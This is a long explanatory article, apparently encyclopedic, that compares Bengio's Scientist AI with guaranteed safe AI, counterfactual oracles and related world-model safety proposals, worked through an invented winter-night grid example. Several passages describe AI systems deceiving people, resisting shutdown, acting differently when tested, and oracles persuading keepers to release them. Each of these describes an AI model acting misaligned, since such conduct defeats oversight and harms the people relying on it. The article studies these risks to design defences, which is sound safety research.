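# Scientist AI compared with guaranteed safe AI and other safety proposals built on world models

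## Why some safety proposals start from a model of the world

Developers usually train advanced AI systems to produce outputs that score well, and whatever a system learns about the world ends up in the same network that chooses its outputs. Several proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, would separate this knowledge from the choice of outputs. They start with a world model, a representation of how the world works that can be used to predict what would happen, or infer what is true, under given conditions. Either something separate from the model chooses actions, or the system takes none. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues set out one such proposal, Scientist AI, in 2025. Others are older, and some have little in common with Scientist AI except that they start from a world model.

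### World models and policies

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats the rules of the board game Go as a world model. About a page of code is enough to work out the next board position from the current position and a move. To choose a move, a player also needs a policy, a rule that takes in the situation and returns an action. A good policy for Go is much harder to obtain than the rules, because perfect play is computationally out of reach and strong play took a large neural network, AlphaGo. A patient person could check the page of rules in an afternoon, but nobody could check AlphaGo's network that way.

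The formal definitions show the same split. In slightly simplified notation from Zhu (2026), *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a model of how an environment changes is p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. A policy is π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of what the agent has seen and done, and the task g, which appears only in the policy. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, conclude that in robotics a world model does nothing until an engineer couples it to a mechanism for planning or control.

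Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and the survey *World Models* (2026) reports that it has no universally accepted definition. Some people apply it to video generators that produce convincing footage but cannot predict the result of an action. Zhu's own definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The safety proposals need a definition at least that broad, because one uses weighted statements in ordinary language and another uses a mathematical description of physical dynamics. A world model does not have to cover everything, since a model of the atmosphere can be good enough for weather forecasts without including anything about hospitals.

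Go is a favorable example for this approach because its rules are already known. A model of weather, machines and people has to be learned largely from data, and Bengio and colleagues concede that model-based methods have generally done less well in such cases. They also explain that a planner searching an overconfident model for the best plan tends to find "false treasures", plans that look excellent only because the model is wrong about them. A model therefore has to represent uncertainty in its predictions to be suitable for judging plans.

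### Theories, posteriors and hidden facts

One way to represent doubt is to hold many theories at once. A theory here is one candidate explanation of the data, usually a set of cause-and-effect statements, and Bayes' rule gives each its weight:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last factor, the prior, is the theory's weight before anyone looks at the data. Scientist AI's prior favours short theories and falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely, and the data must be about a thousand times more probable under the longer theory to make the two equally likely. The weights that result from the calculation are called the posterior.

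The system predicts by averaging over the theories in proportion to those weights. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and have equal priors, but only one predicts that some action is harmful. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, and if it settles on the other one, the system won't predict the harm. Averaging gives the prediction of harm half the weight, which may be enough to stop the action.

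A theory can refer to latent variables, which nobody observes directly and whose values must be inferred from observations. The latent variable that matters most in this debate is whether a claim is true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" in training text. The observed fact is that a person wrote it, and training a system only to predict text does not specifically require it to infer whether the sentence is true.

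A system's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent probability happens. Calibration is desirable in a system that estimates risks, but it offers limited reassurance. A forecast of what a liar will say next can be perfectly calibrated without showing whether the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues note that careful calibration does not rule out deception or bias when the probabilities concern the wrong variable.

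### Answering and acting

An agent selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about, while a system that only answers questions does not, even if its answers have large effects. Bengio and colleagues break agency into affordances (the range of things a system can do), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They treat each as a matter of degree and claim that dangerous agency requires all three. For example, a classifier trained in the standard way to assign probabilities to labels has no goal in their sense, but it acquires a preference if the trainer artificially counts one label twice as heavily as another.

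*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between honestly predicting what agents will do, including their lies and schemes, and making predictions in order to steer events. An AI is supposed to be able to do the first without the second, just as a detective can work out where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything.

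Some safety proposals start from a model of the world because training systems to pursue goals goes wrong in several known ways. People cannot state their goals without leaving loopholes, which a strong optimiser will find. Even when a goal is well stated, a system can learn a different one that matches it during training and diverges afterwards. A system that maximises a reward signal may do best by seizing control of the signal. An agent with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve much once switched off. Some of these concerns are still arguments about future machines, but the 2026 paper also cites experiments in which existing models deceived people, resisted shutdown or changed their behaviour when they detected a test. Bengio and colleagues hypothesise that these problems come from goals that no designer specified, which systems pick up by imitating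 people and by being rewarded for pleasing them. Not every proposal built on a world model depends on this hypothesis, and some still give systems goals but try to make those goals safe.

The proposals share the idea that knowledge of the world can be built and checked separately from the system that acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest reason for this separation. Without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but harm depends on the effects of those outputs. A world model lets engineers judge a plan by its predicted effects, so there is less need to understand the planner. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly describes Scientist AI as separating prediction from "outcome-seeking agency".

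The separation is less clean than it sounds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals already has a world model, which an outsider can recover from its policy alone. Their method offers the agent goals of an either-or kind. Since the agent is competent, the branch it goes for tends to be the one with the better chance of success, and enough of these choices pin down the probabilities of the environment. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

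√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals in the goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a fifty-fifty transition, a flawless agent and goals of 51 sub-goals, that comes to 0.1. Longer goals tighten the bound. For agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action, the method recovers nothing, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better.

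The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose dynamics never change, so it does not apply directly to a city or an economy. It still weakens the objection that a capable agent could do without a world model. More likely, the agent has one that nobody has inspected. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a given goal would do next, doing it, and feeding back the result.

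### The oracle

The idea of an AI that only answers questions, known as an oracle AI, is an old one in AI safety. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling a system that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. These challenges arise because an answer can itself affect the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle with its own goals could persuade its keepers to release it. They then assume the worst case, in which the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent reward-maximiser and at least one possible answer leads to its escape.

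Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic process waits for the event in question and rewards the oracle according to how well its answer matches. In every other case, the operators switch the oracle off with zero reward before reading its answer. Since only unread answers can bring a reward, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

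The reward uses a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its honest expectation. Squared error is the usual example. If an event has a true chance of 10 percent, a forecaster who states 10 percent has an expected penalty of 0.09, while one who states 0 or 20 percent has an expected penalty of 0.10.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem. A small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in a market that reacts to forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company headed for a profit of 6 therefore earns 7.8 after the network publishes a forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but nothing in the training rewards finding it. The network's error went to zero on the hidden forecasts but stayed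 above zero on the published ones. The design has two limitations. Its answers describe a world in which nobody read them, and it can take only questions that an automatic process can score.

Bengio and colleagues place their work in the line of oracle research but distinguish it from earlier work, which mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already had its own aims. They want a training process that makes such aims very unlikely to form. Their plan is more ambitious and depends much more on a claim about what training produces.

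### Six proposals and four questions

Six designs come into the comparison.

- Scientist AI is Bengio's proposed non-agentic system, which explains data and gives probabilities for statements instead of pursuing goals.
- Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals, named by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in which a verifier shows, relative to a world model, that a system meets a safety specification. The specification states precisely which effects on the world are acceptable.
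- Predictive conditioning takes a pretrained language model as a predictor and gets useful output by choosing the situation it has to predict.
- Microscope AI means training a predictive network, never deploying it, and reading out what it has learned so that people can use the knowledge.
- Objective-driven AI is a design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun for an agent that plans with a learned world model so as to minimise fixed costs, some of them safety costs.
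- Assistance games, which Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has championed, are formal models in which an AI serves a person's objective without knowing for certain what that objective is.

These six proposals overlap. Bengio and Russell both co-authored the guaranteed safe AI paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues count earlier work by each of them as a central example of the approach.

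The designs differ in what they use as a world model, what assurance they give, who defines harm and which part of the system acts as an agent. The world model might be a set of equations, a weighted collection of theories or the inside of a language model, and some of these are easier to inspect than others. The assurance might be a proof, a probability or an informal argument, and each depends on assumptions that may be false. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally settle the criteria for acceptable risk, but someone would still have to turn the outcome into a formula or a threshold. Scientist AI puts agency in separate code around the predictor, while LeCun designs the whole system as an agent.

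### A winter night on the grid

The following case is invented, and no real grid or incident lies behind it.

On a cold, still evening in January, the operator of a regional electricity grid must decide how much reserve to carry overnight. Reserve is spare generating capacity kept ready in case a power station or transmission line fails. Keeping it ready uses fuel and costs money every night, though on nearly every night nothing fails. An AI system that plans the grid's operation proposes carrying less reserve than usual. Some older gas units would shut down before midnight, and the grid would rely on imports from the neighbouring region and on a forecast that the wind will pick up before the morning peak.

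If the forecast for the night is right, the plan saves fuel and no customer notices. If a large power station fails while the wind is still low, the smaller reserve may run out, and the operator would have to cut power to whole districts to keep the rest of the grid running. One of those districts contains a hospital with backup generators that, according to a contractor's report, passed their last test.

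The harm to avoid is the hospital losing power for more than an hour. The controller on duty can see the plan but cannot retrace the calculations behind it, and she must accept or refuse it before the gas units are due to shut down.

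## Scientist AI: probabilities for statements about the world, from a system without goals

Scientist AI would tell the controller how likely the hospital is to lose power for more than an hour if she accepts the night's plan for the grid, but it would not make the plan. It has two designs. In the first, which Bengio and colleagues published in 2025, one neural network writes theories about the world and another answers questions by averaging over them. The 2026 design centres on a single trained component, the Predictor, which gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language. It comes with a theorem about how often training would produce a dangerous Predictor, but the theorem is reassuring only if two quantities that nobody can yet measure are small.

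### Theories first, answers second

The first part of the 2025 design is the world model, a neural network that generates theories from data. Each theory is a causal model, a set of statements with arrows running from causes to effects. Training should make the network generate each theory T with a probability equal to its posterior given the data D, P(T | D), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T).

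Computing exact probabilities from this proportion would require scoring every possible theory, which no computer can do. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample objects in proportion to a score. Here the score is P(D | T) × P(T), and it has to be computed for only one theory at a time.

The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y. Ideally it would return

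P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all theories T. (In this form, the formula assumes that the question is not itself evidence for or against any theory.) The sum is far too long to work out, so a second neural network learns to approximate it, largely from simulated examples. The world model samples a theory, the theory generates a case, and the network practises on the case. More computing power buys more practice without any new data.

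The winter plan can serve as an example, with invented numbers. In one theory, power stations and imports fail independently of each other, and the hospital has a 0.02 percent chance of a long outage under the plan. In another, the cold that strains local power stations also strains the neighbouring region, so imports run short when the grid most needs them, and the chance is 2 percent. If the first theory has a weight of 80 percent given the data and the second has 20 percent, the inference machine returns 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 2, or about 0.4 percent. A system that used only the more likely theory would return 0.02 percent, about a twentieth of that.

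The average is only as good as the theories that go into it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. It shows how high you are, but you can't rule out a higher peak somewhere you haven't been. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least misses none of those. If nobody had thought of the second theory about the cold and the system did not find it either, the controller would receive 0.02 percent and have no way to detect that a theory was missing.

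For any well-posed question, the data and the prior determine one correct probability, and the system should get closer to it as computing power grows. This is the main attraction of the 2025 design. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with AI agents, whose capacity for deception tends to grow with computing power. But the system would be sure to reach the correct probability only with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. They also concede that researchers have tried these sampling methods only on specialised theories, short enough that a network much smaller than today's leading models could generate them.

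### Keeping the intelligence and removing the goals

Bengio and colleagues name intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as the three conditions for dangerous agency. Scientist AI keeps intelligence but limits affordances to outputting probabilities, and a fully trained system would have no freedom to choose a different probability. The design is also meant to remove goal-directedness entirely, because training fits the network to fixed data and simulated cases and never rewards or penalizes it for the events its answers cause. The system also keeps no memory of earlier questions, which makes it harder to pursue anything over time. Removing one condition should be enough, but the design targets two in case either measure partly fails.

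The training objective does not constrain answers to questions with impossible conditions, such as a question about a night when the hospital both has and lacks power. A conditional probability is the probability of the condition and the answer together, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this ratio is zero over zero, and every answer satisfies the objective equally well. Any hidden goal in the network could then sway the answer without making it less accurate, so the design calls for a check that rejects impossible or extremely improbable conditions.

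### From whole theories to single statements

In the 2026 design, the Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. The user no longer gets a posterior over whole theories. *The Case for Scientist AI* is a plain-language account from LawZero, the research organisation with which Bengio and most of his co-authors are affiliated. Its example is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of the next word rather than of a statement being true. Causal models still define the correct answer in the mathematics, and users see fragments of them as explanations.

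The data also change before training, when contextualization turns each piece of raw text into one of two kinds of record. A factual record states something that somebody measured, computed or proved. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. The contractor's sentence "the generators passed their last test" would become "the contractor's report of 3 November stated that the generators passed their last test", which is true even if the generators failed.

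Contextualization is meant to stop the network from imitating its sources. Ordinary text contains lies and pleas for survival, and a network that learns to continue the text learns to continue those too. As evidence, LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that models trained on text that mentions bad behaviour become more likely to reproduce it. This finding is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that contextualization would solve it. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization has to achieve but do not give an algorithm for doing so.

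If most records only report who said what, the Predictor might never learn to estimate whether the claims are true. A second trained component, the Explainer, is meant to prevent this. For each query, it proposes a small set of latent statements that might help explain the matter, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Whenever a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. Training adjusts the probabilities so that the latent statements account better for the records, which gives the Predictor practice in estimating the probability of facts that nobody observed. In use, the system can draw several such sets, average the results and show the user the statements behind the averaged probability.

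For the grid plan, the Explainer might propose that the generators really passed their test and that the test ran them under full load. Suppose the Predictor gives the full-load test a probability of 60 percent. If the generators have a 2 percent chance of failing when the test was under full load and a 22 percent chance when it was not, their overall chance of failing is 10 percent. If the plan also carries a 4 percent chance of a long power cut in the hospital's district, and the two failures are independent, the chance of both is again 0.4 percent. The explanation helps the controller more than the number does, because it shows that most of the generator risk comes from not knowing how the contractor ran the test, which she can ask the hospital about.

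All this depends on the sentence "the generators passed their test" having the same meaning inside the network as it has for the controller. It might instead come to mean something like "a contractor would say so". Bengio and colleagues reply that the plain factual meaning compresses the data best. One fact about the generators can explain the contractor's report, the maintenance log and the fuel bill, while a variable about what contractors say has to account for each separately. A distorted meaning would also have to survive translations, paraphrases and contradictions. They do not claim to prove this. They call these assumptions premises that need testing, for instance with pairs of queries that differ only in whether a sentence states a fact or reports a claim. They also acknowledge that the wider problem of extracting what a network has learned is only partly solved.

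### Training that ignores consequences

Even an accurate predictor could have an incentive to influence the outcomes it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup footballer who wants to predict his own team's result. He can forecast a defeat and then throw the game. Consequence-invariance is meant to remove this incentive by requiring that nothing in training reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what its answers cause after deployment. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects when asked about them. If engineers later record what happened, they can use the records in a future training run, but not in the current one.

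The rule excludes some ordinary engineering. A grid operator that tried two versions of the Predictor for a winter and kept the one with fewer blackouts would break the rule by selecting for consequences. Companies routinely improve products this way, so following the rule would take some discipline.

Bengio and colleagues also give the rule a mathematical form. In 2025 they had described a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal, which breaks a symmetry. The 2026 definition covers every reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. For each one, training must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike.

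Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy alone would leave a Predictor free to steer the marker. The symmetry requires any pull to the right at position 5 to be matched by an equal pull to the left at position −5, so no Predictor that satisfies it can drive the marker to 5 from every starting point. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it could still drive the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. They add that the formal requirement is hard to test from outside, and that its exact relation to the plain rule needs more work.

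Some forecasts affect their own accuracy. The 2025 design could handle these by estimating probabilities in a hypothetical world where the answer has no influence, much as the counterfactual oracle does. In the 2026 design, the code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, looks for a forecast that remains correct after its release, such as the profit forecast of 10.5 in the oracle's toy market. If there are several, the Scaffold chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit.

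Sometimes no forecast stays correct once the controller acts on it. Suppose she refuses the plan whenever the forecast risk of a long hospital outage tonight is above 0.1 percent, and the true risk is 0.4 percent with the plan and 0.05 percent with the usual reserve. A forecast of 0.4 percent would make her refuse, lowering the true risk to 0.05 percent, while a forecast of 0.05 percent would make her accept, raising it to 0.4 percent. The Scaffold may then release the forecast with the smallest error, which here is just over 0.1 percent and matches neither the risk with the plan nor the risk with the usual reserve. She would do better to ask what the risk would be if she accepted the plan, since that answer does not depend on what she decides.

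### Answering or abstaining

Before the Scaffold releases an answer q, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The designers have described a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once if the answer goes out and once if the system stays silent. With c for the context, the guardrail computes

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, release nothing)

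and counts any negative result as zero. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns a symbol that means "no prediction". In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent and the chance that this answer leads to harm at 30 percent, so the user gets no number.

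The controller would get her answer. If it is 0.4 percent, she refuses the plan. If the operator's rules also tell her to refuse when the system gives no answer, the hospital's risk is 0.05 percent either way, so Δ is zero and the system releases the answer. An anonymous user who asked which single line failure would leave the hospital without power the longest would probably get no answer.

The same comparison applies to the plan itself, with the usual reserve as the safe default. Raising the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.4 percent multiplies the odds by about eight, which gives a Δ of 2.1. With α at 0.7, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the guardrail blocks the plan. This measure blocks smaller increases in risk when the event is rare. A plan that raised the risk from 30 to 40 percent would have a Δ of only 0.44 and would pass, even though it adds far more expected harm.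 People who set α therefore also need to consider the baseline risk.

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That assumption would fail on the grid if the controller took silence to mean no objection. They leave such cases to separate analysis. They also leave the choice of H to people, calling it an important and very difficult normative question.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

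A half-trained Predictor makes errors, and some patterns of error would let a disaster past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering anything. The limit covers the whole deployment, whereas α covers a single answer. To state the theorem, they sort all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. Two quantities matter:

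- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's settings are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In the proof, the Predictor falls into some loss band at each step. The dangerous fraction of that band was at most R_shell at the start, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad, so it is now at most C_bad × R_shell. An average over all the bands cannot exceed the largest value, so the same bound holds overall.

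If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. But the theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If it were a trillion, the bound would be 1, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, so the case for safety depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

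They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence, and errors in a trained network often have a common cause. For example, a Predictor that had missed the link between cold weather and import shortages would underestimate the risk on every cold night because of that single gap in its knowledge.

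A more detailed version of the argument uses geometry instead of assuming independence. The Predictors in a loss band can differ from the posterior in a huge number of directions, only a few of which matter for H. If the errors spread evenly, the chance that a large share of them falls in the harmful directions shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Bengio and colleagues concede that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions where the loss barely changes. A gap that matters only on a few cold nights a year might lie along such a direction, since it would reduce overall accuracy very little.

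The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only if something it does respond to happened to correlate with danger. Researchers could look for such correlations by checking whether gradients and similar quantities predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. They could also train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones at similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it.

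The parts of the argument have different standing:

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| Confident errors become rare as training continues | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
| The bound C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Argued, and open to testing |
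| The ideal posterior, behind the guardrail, stays within A_safe | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

The result about confident errors concerns the average over many questions, so a Predictor can still be badly overconfident on a rare one. The questions that matter most to a grid operator are about rare events. The last row matters because small risks add up. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added, the odds would be almost 150 times higher, even though every answer had passed the guardrail.

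A simpler result does not depend on C_bad being small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior itself would be. This result does not cover the intermediate Predictors produced during training.

### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit the theorem to misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. It does not cover human misuse, agents that engineers build around the Predictor, groups of interacting Predictors, or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

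They also leave open whether the posterior gives the hazard a realistic probability. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so if the data contain no evidence of the link between cold weather and import shortages, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will count as safe and still mislead the controller. For the hospital, this may well be a more likely failure than a scheming Predictor, since it can happen simply because the data include no winter like this one.

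The 2026 paper reports no experiments and lists tests of contextualization, caution and its assumptions about meaning as future work. The full design would train the Predictor from scratch, but the paper suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide earlier evidence about whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. The fine-tuned model would, however, keep whatever it had already learned from imitating people.

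### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections to their design, including that an agent could form inside the network even though nothing in training rewards it. They reply that a hidden agent would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to make consistently false safety judgments, a pattern that would be rare at any given loss. They admit that the first part of this reply works only for thoughts the network can put into words. The second part repeats the claim about R_shell, so it will do little to persuade anyone who doubts that claim.

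A related worry, which Bengio and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that some theories might fit the data well but also carry hidden goals. The 2025 answer is that a hidden goal makes a theory longer, which lowers its prior, and uses computation that the network needs for accurate prediction. A further answer, from 2026, is that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself, and that giving such an agent some probability should make the guardrail more cautious. The argument about length is convincing for goals added to a theory that works without them, but less so when the best explanation of the data already involves agents. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said that the threat needed more research.

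Scientist AI also has difficulty with contested claims. Contextualization can record that somebody called a policy unfair without settling whether it was, and Bengio and colleagues promise accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false. "The hospital loses power for more than an hour" meets that condition, but "The plan shares the risk of blackouts fairly between districts" may not. An operator who wanted the guardrail to prevent unfair plans would first have to define fairness in terms that the Predictor could assess.

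The most important practical objection is that useful systems have to act. They search for information, run experiments and respond to what they find, and a system that only returns probabilities might lose out to competitors that do more. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Scaffold can do these things under explicit rules while the Predictor stays unchanged. In 2025 they had already sketched how a system could choose the experiments most likely to reduce uncertainty between theories and leave people to carry them out. That may be enough for much scientific work. But if a power grid needs decisions every few minutes, its operator would have to build an acting system around the Predictor, and the theorem does not cover that system.

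## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI starts with a system that acts, which Bengio's theorem about the Predictor does not cover. Developers may build this system by any method, including training a large neural network that nobody understands, as long as they can give a checkable argument that its effects will stay within stated limits. Dalrymple wrote the 2024 paper with colleagues including Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper credits the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

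### What the verifier needs

By the paper's definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a high-assurance, quantitative guarantee of safety. Three components together produce it.

| Component | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The state of the environment and an action of the AI system | What may happen next, with probabilities or ranges |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | Whether it is acceptable |
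| Verifier | The AI system or its plan, the world model and the specification | A certificate that others can check, or a failure |

A safety specification usually covers much less than everything people want. It may forbid a system from copying itself to other computers, changing its own code or communicating outside certain channels, without ranking the outcomes it allows. For the winter night, it could require that the hospital not lose power for more than an hour, while leaving fuel costs to the planner.

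Without a world model, the operator could still write a rule about the plan itself, such as "keep at least 1,500 megawatts in reserve", and a short program could check that the plan obeys it. But whether 1,500 megawatts will keep the hospital supplied depends on which power stations can fail together, how long the wind stays low and whether the neighbouring region can export power. The rule covers none of these factors, so without a model of the grid, a proof that the plan obeys the rule doesn't show whether the hospital will stay supplied.

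One common form of guarantee is

P(harm | π, M) ≤ ε for every M in 𝓜

where π is the policy that chooses the actions, M is a world model, 𝓜 is the set of models under consideration and ε is the probability of harm that people are willing to accept. If 𝓜 has one member, this is an ordinary bound on a probability. If it has several and nobody can justify weights for them, which is the situation called Knightian uncertainty, the bound has to hold in the worst of them. Scientist AI would average instead, which is how it reached about 0.4 percent for the hospital from theories that gave 0.02 and 2 percent. A verifier that has to cover both theories can certify nothing below 2 percent.

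A capable planner probably has its own world model, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests, but for the proof, the verifier can use a separate model that people have read and debated. A planner with a hidden goal of causing blackouts would still have to submit plans that pass the verifier's check.

### The ladders, and Bengio's place on them

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by level. For world models, the levels run from 0, which has no explicit model, to 5. At Level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2 a machine-learned generator produces causal models, and people can test it by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models written by human experts. Level 3 requires experts to audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs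 no particular model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A higher level is not always better for a given task. Grid engineers already write and audit models of lines and generators, so Level 3 is realistic for that part of the winter plan. Level 4 is not achievable for imports, because nobody can derive the neighbouring region's export decisions from physics. At Level 5 the hospital's specification is false, because in some possible worlds the hospital loses power whatever the operator does. Only rules about the system's own conduct could hold at that level.

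The levels for specifications run from 0, meaning no specification, to 7. People can write a specification by hand, an AI system can draft one, or a learning algorithm can infer one from human judgments. If nobody can read a learned specification, a proof that a plan satisfies it gives the controller very little idea of what has been guaranteed. Verifiers have the most levels, from 0, meaning no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Testing falls at the lower levels and formal proof at the upper ones.

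The paper puts the world model in Bengio's approach at Level 2, or possibly higher if the learned generator passes further checks. This rating was for an early version. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio starts from the danger of an AI that is confidently wrong about the harm an action could do. The rating fits the theory-writing network of the 2025 design fairly well. The 2026 Predictor would be harder to rate because its users see only fragments of causal models, so an expert trying to audit the full theories would have much less to read.

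A system can meet the paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI without having what the paper considers a strong guarantee. The definition allows a developer to offer a proof that the system will converge towards satisfying the specification as data or computing power grows, but the paper says elsewhere that strong guarantees need verifiers at Level 8 or above. A proof of convergence does not show how far the system still is from satisfying the specification when the controller has to make a decision.

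Scientist AI's result about approaching the ideal posterior is this kind of guarantee about the limit. Its later theorem improves on this with a bound, C_bad × R_shell, that holds at every step of training. But nobody can measure either factor, so a verifier could not certify a numerical value for the bound.

### A verified system, with its bill

seL4 is the best-known example of what a proof can do in practice. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification does not allow. In the framework's terms, the system is the 8,700 lines of C code, the world model is a mathematical account of how C programs behave on the processor, and the specification is a roughly 4,900-line description of what the kernel should do.

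The proof came to about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C, and took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools. Writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Testing had already found 16 bugs, and the proof work found another 144. In 2009 the result still depended on the team's unproven assumption that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly worked correctly.

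American military researchers later put the kernel to a harder test. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by professional hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. It adds that proofs have scaled poorly with system size. At seL4's rate, a million lines of control software would need about 2,300 person-years. That is why few engineers outside aviation, cryptography and defence have attempted such proofs, and why *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 framework paper, puts so much hope in AI that writes them.

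Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the boldest version of that argument a year earlier, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They call for provably compliant systems, meaning hardware, software or institutions that provably meet a formal specification. They argue that a machine much cleverer than its testers will find any flaw the testers missed, and that only a proof can rule out every flaw. People would not need to find the proof themselves, because a powerful AI could find it and a simple program could check it. When a neural network has learned a useful skill, they would have AI extract that skill and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can handle.

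They present this as the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI. The case is strong for software, and seL4 is good evidence for it. It weakens as specifications extend to the physical world, because a proof about a chip or a laboratory instrument also depends on the physics and measurements in the model. The extraction step also hasn't been shown to work on networks close to the size of modern ones.

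### Safeguarded AI, before and after its change of course

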